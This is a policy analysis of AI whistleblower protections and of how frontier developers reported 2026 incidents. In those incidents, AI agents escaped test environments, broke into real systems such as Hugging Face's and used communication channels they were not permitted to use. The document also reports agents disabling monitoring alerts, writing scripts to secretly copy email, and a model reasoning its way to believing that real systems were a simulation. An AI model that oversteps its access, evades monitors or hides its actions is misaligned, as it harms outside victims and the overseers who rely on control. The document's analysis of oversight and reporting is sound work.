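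Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the section does not spell out back pay or damages and lets companies send these disputes to private arbitration. LawAI sees other weaknesses but is less worried about damages, because it reads the Act as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies to these cases. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

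SB 53 would have done little for Kokotajlo. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but those disclosures go to officials and colleagues. The Act does not expressly protect a warning to the public, even in an emergency, and it does not mention companies taking back equity.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators replaced this with the narrower definition. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Three months earlier, Newsom's working group had advised the state to protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

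Excluding contractors is hard to justify on safety grounds. LawAI points out that frontier developers often rely on contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Someone hired to find dangerous behaviour may therefore have less protection than a staff accountant. The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws all cover contractors and reports of hazards that break no law.

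Critics also object to the Act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that the threshold counts only the harm from a single incident, so a model might threaten hundreds of lives in separate accidents without meeting it. Luskin criticizes the Act for excluding risks from lawful federal activity, citing the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough.

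Some of this criticism goes too far. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a danger exists before anyone is hurt. The Public Press describes the law as protecting almost nobody before harm occurs, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm. But those four kinds determine which employees are covered, not what they may report. Employees also don't have to prove that more than 50 people would die, since reasonable cause to believe it is enough. Rosenberg's underlying worry is still sound. An employee who is unsure whether a court will find a fear reasonable may stay quiet, and few people can estimate the casualties of an accident that has never happened.

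Senator Wiener defended the bill as a "very bold new step" to protect warnings about practices that may be legal. That protection was new in California's general law, though not in the industries in the Public Press's comparison. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said that protecting too many people would let some use the law unfairly against companies and endanger trade secrets. This concern is reasonable for leaks to the press, but SB 53 never protected those. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, and a contractor who tests an unreleased model already knows the secrets. A better argument for the narrow definition is that safety staff usually understand the risks best, so officials would receive fewer mistaken reports. Legislators could have kept that benefit while including contractors who do the same work.

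### Europe's directive and the pending federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, former workers and people who work for a company's suppliers. LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI. A worker with reasonable grounds to believe information is true may report it inside the company or directly to an authority. The directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when an authority has not acted in time or the public faces imminent danger.

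The directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, a limit that is less restrictive than it would be in California because the AI Act imposes broader duties. An employee who believes a company is ignoring a systemic risk can describe that failure as a breach of Article 55, without having to predict 50 deaths.

No federal statute protects AI employees in general. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of state laws, court doctrines and federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had written to OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national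 security, even if no law had been broken. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this standard is familiar because federal whistleblower law has used it for decades, without requiring that a catastrophe happen first. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration under agreements signed in advance.

Congress has not passed the whistleblower bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. The defence bill was also unfinished, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*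 (2026) called its future uncertain on 17 November. If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress.

The June 2026 draft of a separate House package contained its own whistleblower protections, but it would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. One sponsor's office said these would include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress overrode SB 53's disclosure duties without replacing them, failing to meet those duties would no longer be a violation that California employees could safely report.

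### A contractor who finds an unreported break-in

Suppose a self-employed contractor tests a new agent for a large developer. She finds in the logs that the agent left the test network and entered a hospital's computers. It read some files but harmed no patient. A manager thanks her and asks her to leave the matter to the company. A month later, the hospital still doesn't know, and no authority has received a report. If she goes to the authorities herself, her protection depends largely on where she works.

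| Regime | Does it cover a contractor? | Would it protect this report? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless a court decides that she is really an employee | Probably not; even a covered employee would need reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger or a broken law |
| New York, under its existing whistleblower law | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes that there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
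| European Union | Yes | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company breached the AI Act |
| Proposed federal Act | Yes | Probably, if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific, but it is not yet law |

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to an agent that escapes from a test. In Europe, the contractor would not have to resolve this before reporting, because the directive requires only reasonable grounds. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would strengthen her case.

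In California, the contractor who found the break-in could tell a covered employee, who might then be able to go to the Attorney General. But the company could end her contract for raising the matter at all. The company's silence would be a violation only if the harm were much worse. If a patient had died because the developer lost control of the agent, SB 53 would have required a report, and any employee could have safely reported the company for missing the deadline. The contractor would still have no protection. In November 2026, a panel convened by Newsom recommended covering contractors and former employees, as CalMatters reported.

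### Evidence of use

California's employee protections have been in force since 1 January 2026, but there is no official public count of how often employees have used them. The Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a first anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed by 1 January 2027. The summary will exclude reports made through a company's internal channel, even if they led to a correction, and reports that other employees make under the general law.

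In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They add that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. California wrote SB 53's burden of proof for this kind of dispute, but it applies only after a protected disclosure. A concern about child safety in a chatbot would rarely meet the state's definition of a catastrophic risk, so an employee in a similar dispute would usually qualify only if she had reported a violation of the law.

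## The AI incidents of 2026: what was reported, to whom and how late

The public learned about the AI incidents of 2026 mainly from the companies involved, and in some cases from a victim, a journalist or an outside researcher. In each incident, an AI agent attacked or used a real system that the agent's developer had not meant it to access. Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president, has attributed such incidents to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico.

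### Five cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx dates the start to 9 July. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, places the attack on Hugging Face itself between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

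A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public email address. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. In May, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and told them only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

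*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three break-ins by Anthropic's models. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Three different models entered the systems of three real organisations.

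In October, Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious cases. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, Hoefer reports. Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all, and the department processed none of them. In another test, on 18 July, a model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through a website. A spam filter caught it before any detective saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

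Fischer and Presta give durations rather than full dates for the Australian and Google cases. Fortune was covering the Australian breach by 23 September.

| Case | Happened | Developer discovered it | Those affected or a government learned from the developer | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already found the intrusion | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 11 days to discovery, 1 more to OpenAI's disclosure |
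| OpenAI agent and Australian Medicare portal | June | — | About a month after discovery | By 23 September | About a month from discovery to notice, and about three months from breach to press coverage |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | — | — | After a newspaper's enquiry | Nearly two months before Google told the public |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | About three to four months to discovery of the earliest case, then 3 days to notice and 3 more to disclosure |
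| Anthropic's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Four to five months to discovery of the first, then one to two and a half weeks to notice |
| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days to discovery, 9 to notice, 2 to disclosure |

PJ Media dates the 19 visa applications to August 2025, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates them to August 2026, which fits Hoefer's account better.

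### Most of the delay came before discovery

The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip, but did not know about it for the first 72 days. The legal deadlines start only once a company knows of or suspects an incident, so even a 72-hour rule covering this case could have shortened the delay by only about six days.

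Victims don't reliably notice break-ins. Hugging Face detected its intruder within a week, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Spot checks would probably have missed them too. Anthropic found break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

Anthropic also missed a case in its own search. The AI agent it used to look through the transcripts overlooked a batch in which the model had internet access. SecurityWeek reported that staff found the batch in August while compiling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

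All four break-ins happened in tests that the same partner had built, and in each test a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. If somebody had noticed the January case at the time and checked the partner's other tests, the three later break-ins would probably not have happened. This is the year's best evidence that the feedback loop can prevent harm, and that it works only when somebody reads the logs.

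### The Hugging Face attack under the legal definitions

Hundreds of agents attacking another company's servers without instructions is a loss-of-control incident by any ordinary standard, but it is much less clear whether a developer had to report it.

| Rule | Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Someone gains access to or takes a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | No, because nobody was hurt |
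| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, because the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control was lost, but nobody was hurt |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit it | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | No |
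| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act | Breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |

Of the four SB 53 clauses, only the one on deception deserves a long argument. METR investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission and published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

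A prosecutor could call this a deceptive way round OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could answer that agents that exploit an opening have not necessarily deceived anyone. The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't settle the matter, because it covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The two sides would then argue about whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The scale of the coordination suggests that it did, but OpenAI could point to METR's finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

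Fischer and Presta's view that no breakout has clearly met the state-law bar is therefore fair, as long as "clearly" stays in the sentence.

The Anthropic break-ins make the deception clause look even harder to apply. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done. But one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the real internet was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic later replayed the episode to one of its automatic monitors, the monitor accepted that reasoning and concluded that nothing real was at stake. Lawyers would have to decide whether a model can deceive its developer by reaching a convenient false conclusion, and researchers can't yet say with confidence what the model believed.

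Another Anthropic case comes closer to the European statutory definition than the Hugging Face attack does. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic's July account mentioned access to several hundred rows of data but did not mention any deletion. If the data concerned identifiable people in the EU, a lawyer could argue that Claude's attack breached rules protecting a fundamental right.

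OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. If all these events had been reportable, it would have had until 25 July to report the attack under the Code and until 4 August under California's law. It went public on 21 July, before both deadlines. A month's wait over the Australian breach would have missed every deadline in force or enacted. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police after nine days, which would have met California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. Faster deadlines would have helped in some of these cases, but only if the definitions of a reportable incident had covered them.

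### What the EU AI Office did with the reports

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, whether or not the Act required it to. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Office was dissatisfied with what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered.

The Office sent the two companies more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it did so because the Commission still lacked an overall picture despite the companies' incident reports, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and which incidents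 had affected Europe. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the summer. Both companies had replied by 24 November.

In early December, the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Several outlets call this an investigation, which it is in everyday language, but the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected it to do so that month or in January 2027.

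Those sources also said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, without having to prove that the attack on Hugging Face met the definition of a serious incident. The Commission would still have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing.

The AI Office has been slow compared with the pace of AI development. Nearly five months after the attack, it was still reading answers to its questions. By September, Anthropic had already compared the models involved in its incidents with two newer ones.

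### One disclosure led to another

The fastest correction of the year began on 21 July, when OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own test records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and identified three break-ins the next. Matias and Zhang likewise describe developers finding similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

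A confidential report to California's emergency office might never have reached Anthropic, and the internet connection in Irregular's tests might have stayed open for months. This is a serious argument for warning other developers immediately, even if the technical details have to wait until someone fixes the flaw.

Public disclosure also led to outside investigations, though these required the developers' consent. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked than in the test answers, which early reports had given as their reason for breaking in. This finding affects how to fix the problem, because securing the answers would not remove an agent's reason to study the scoring.

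Anthropic signed its own agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. An auditor under Illinois' law might get less access. But Anthropic chose METR and agreed on the terms, and another developer could refuse to make such an agreement.

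Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved attack commands, The Record reported. The team had to use an open model on its own computers instead. Developers could help future victims by arranging trusted access in advance.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had apparently believed, with some reason, that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, the company withdrew much of that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

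Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript while changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had been recklessly willing to continue with a task that might cause harm. The first explanation called mainly for better-sealed test environments, while the second also requires changes to training.

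Supporters of iterative safety expect people to learn this way. A short incident form filed in July would have recorded the wrong cause. The EU's Code, unlike SB 53, calls for a later root-cause analysis, which could correct such a mistake.

Anthropic also tried to check whether its fixes worked. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are an improvement, but they still attack an outsider too often to be considered corrected. Anthropic is cautious about the result because a model that concludes it is in a simulation may be correct. It could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. New monitors that can block an action in progress reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

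### Pauses, and incidents that followed them

The incidents interrupted training as well as testing, although no authority had ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to stop. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. (Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour.) It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's steps, including a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training environments.

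Anthropic's agents submitted 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after the company had published its findings and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. Its first search had concentrated on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without internet access. The visa applications came from another kind of test, in which models fill in forms and retrieve information from websites. In both kinds of test, a model met an obstacle and carried on into a real system, so the first correction may not have covered the whole problem. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

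OpenAI had a similar incident on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The measures taken in August had not been enough to prevent this. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

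OpenAI may also have missed a warning in the spring. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of its agents used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to leave results and hints for one another. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reported that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it.

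The last of those edits came a week before the start of the Hugging Face episode, in which agents also shared information on an unauthorised board. The two cases may not share a cause, but an engineer who had seen the wiki in May or June would have had good reason to ask whether supposedly isolated agents could find other places to communicate.

### What the law compelled

American law required very little of this disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that no federal statute clearly requires a company to report an AI breakout, and SB 53 probably did not require a report of any of the five cases. Criminal law added little pressure, because the main federal computer crime statute applies to an attacker who intentionally gains access without authorisation, and it is hard to say who the attacker is when an agent acts without instructions.

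European law accounts for more of the reporting. The companies sent incident reports to the AI Office and then answered its requests for information. Both are confidential, so the public knows of them mainly because Virkkunen and her spokesman confirmed they exist.

The rest became public in other ways. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A newspaper's question prompted Google's disclosure, and outside researchers exposed the use of the German wiki. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents it suspected were OpenAI's. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the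 institute's tests.

Anthropic found most of its cases by searching for them. After the fourth break-in, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude. Anthropic found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, and its continuing search for lesser cases led to the October disclosures. A developer that never ran such a search would have had less to disclose and might have looked safer. Readers therefore can't use public incident counts to rank companies unless they know how hard each company looked.

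On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the less serious cases, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that disclosing incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". PJ Media pointed out that the statement set out no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

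## Proposals after the incidents: near-miss reports, independent verification and shutdown powers

The Super Intelligence Force told companies that disclosing incidents was "not optional". A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. Hoefer recounts that three federal agencies published guidance the next day. California went much further in November, with recommendations that include outside testing of unreleased models and a power to shut a model down. As of early December, almost none of this was binding on developers.

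### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote their guidance for the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents, the stage at which the attack on Hugging Face began. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

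This definition would cover the agent that changed settings on another team's server, provided the changes were significant. It depends on which limit the agent crossed, so an engineer can apply it as soon as they read the logs. Under most of SB 53's categories, the same engineer would have to wait to find out whether anyone was hurt.

An event is not primarily a control incident if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read (a prompt injection). This distinction helps a company choose the right fix. The company has to make the agent harder to fool if it obeyed a hidden instruction, but may have to change how it trains agents if the agent crossed a boundary unprompted. However, a long task can involve both causes, and developers would usually rather attribute an incident to an attacker than to a fault in their own model.

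The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an example that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. One of the company's agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections. If so, a correction for one weakness had helped to produce another, and other companies using similar training would want to know about it even though no email was leaked.

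The guidance also covers the later steps of the feedback loop. Companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before the system resumes work. They can share their findings with the three agencies. But the guidance is voluntary, and the companies most likely to follow it are probably those that already search their records. Officials would therefore hear least from the companies that don't, whose reports they need most.

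### Candid reports and later lawsuits

According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. These aims can conflict with liability because an engineer trying to prevent a repeat and a lawyer suing the company both need to know which safeguard failed, when the company noticed and what its staff knew at the time.

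California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of the conflict. Attorney General Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own publications against it, the Associated Press reported. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published neither document.

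The same complaint contains the best argument for compulsory reports. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time the state sued, but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the larger figure. If it is roughly right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents.

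Bonta argues that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards created a public nuisance and that its safety assurances broke unfair competition law. He wants the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC each to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways. The court orders he seeks matter more than the penalties. They would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

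OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It has a point about the wider problem, since Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's safeguards adequate. If a state never sued after a serious attack, for fear of discouraging disclosure, companies could avoid its lawsuits just by publishing a blog post about the attack.

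Aviation's limited immunity, which covers pilots' honest mistakes but not accidents, suggests a compromise. A legislature could forbid officials to use a promptly filed near-miss report as evidence for a penalty, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from activity logs or witnesses. The protection would not apply if someone outside the company suffered serious harm. It would also need an exception for companies that had deliberately ignored a known fault, which could otherwise report the same near miss every month and never fix it. Companies would still have some reason to keep quiet, since investors and customers may punish them for a report that prosecutors cannot use. That is an argument for keeping near-miss reports confidential at first.

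### California's recommendations by step of the loop

Newsom ordered state agencies in September to propose changes to the law by 16 November. In response, the California Government Operations Agency prepared an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with Cal OES and four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Rob Reich. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's proposals, and CalMatters lists more.

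| Step | Under SB 53 | Under the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | No minimum standard for monitoring | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Report | Four narrow kinds of incident, normally within 15 days | More kinds of incident, with critical ones due within 48 hours |
| Analyse | A short statement from the company | Outside verifiers with access to the models, who give regulators their unredacted findings |
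| Correct | The company decides | State safety standards, and an emergency order to shut a model down |
| Check | No outside check required | Continuing assessments by the verifiers, and a Cal OES inquiry after every shutdown order |

The wider categories matter more than the shorter deadline because the break-ins of 2026 mostly fell outside SB 53's four kinds of incident. CalMatters reported that the September order had specifically called for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings.

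Wider categories also mean more reports. If one company had 80 loss-of-control incidents in a few months, Cal OES could receive several reports a week from the industry, and more if near misses counted. It would need people who can tell a trivial fault from the first sign of a serious one. Forty-eight hours is too short for a reliable explanation, as Anthropic's change of mind about its own break-ins showed. A quick notice followed by a root-cause report, as in the EU's Code, would provide both an early warning and a reliable explanation. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' reactions, Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the incident-reporting proposals on a first reading but warned that much depends on the wording of the eventual law.

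SB 53 holds a company to its own safety framework, so a company can avoid trouble by promising little. The recommended state standards would fix this by setting a minimum that every large developer had to meet. Such a minimum is hard to write while testing methods are still immature, which was the main objection to SB 1047. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law modelled on SB 53 would need an agency able to change which developers the law covers and which incidents they must report, since Congress can take years to amend a statute. An agency with similar powers would help a state keep its safety standards current.

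The report also proposes that heavy spending on AI research should be enough for a company to count as a large developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, endorsed this proposal. California law currently would not require a well-funded laboratory with no product to publish a safety framework, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models.

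### Who chooses and pays the verifiers

Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for outside verification of AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Before the final amendments, when the two legislators announced that they would coordinate their bills, SB 813 provided for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write voluntary safety standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. AB 1405 would supply auditors to check whether companies met those standards.

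A registry helps companies that want an audit find a competent auditor, but it doesn't require any company to have one. The November report would make outside verification compulsory for large developers. The state would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that proved incompetent or too close to the industry.

Even well-intentioned organisations risk capture. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", because they want to keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to verifiers itself. Verifiers would find it easier to report bad news if they did not depend on the developer for their next contract. But Bullock notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays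 the verifiers, and a poor decision could reproduce the weakness of Illinois' audits.

Having the state assign verifiers would also cause problems. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and many of their staff have worked for the developers or might like to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave almost nobody to license, while lax rules would let verifiers assess their former colleagues' work. An official with little technical knowledge might also assign a difficult test to an organisation unsuited to it. The state could reduce these risks by having two verifiers repeat each other's most important tests, though this would cost more.

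Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes a more voluntary design from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. The government would authorise a market of competing verifiers. A company that passed an assessment would gain a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, so someone suing it would have to prove otherwise. This would encourage companies to be assessed without requiring them to hire an auditor. It would work badly if companies could choose the most lenient verifier, because an injured person would then have to rebut a presumption based on a weak assessment.

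It is fair to object that compulsory verification would burden companies, though the fees are probably the smallest part of that burden for a company that spends billions on research. Verification throughout training could delay a model whenever a verifier asked for another test, and each outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person it could be stolen from. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. That would make verification more expensive when the state wants more of it. A charge based on spending on AI research would avoid penalising a company for commissioning extra tests.

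These fixed costs can also entrench the largest developers. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advises against a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, "e.g., by concentrating power in a small set of companies". The recommendations mostly avoid this risk by binding only large developers, but a verifier licensed to please the leading companies could still set tests that newcomers would struggle to pass.

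### An emergency order to stop a model

The report's most disputed proposal would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

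That inquiry makes the power part of a feedback loop. An order stops the immediate harm, and the inquiry can show why the model failed and whether officials used the power well. The power is a last resort. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that it is meant for cases in which a developer cannot or will not contain an imminent danger.

A shutdown power would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had finished by 13 July and OpenAI did not identify them as its own until a week later, so officials would have had no model to name in an order. The escape of 20 September is a more useful test. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected that agent within minutes, but nothing halted the training run automatically, and the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Under a 48-hour reporting rule, the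 state might not have heard about the escape until two days later.

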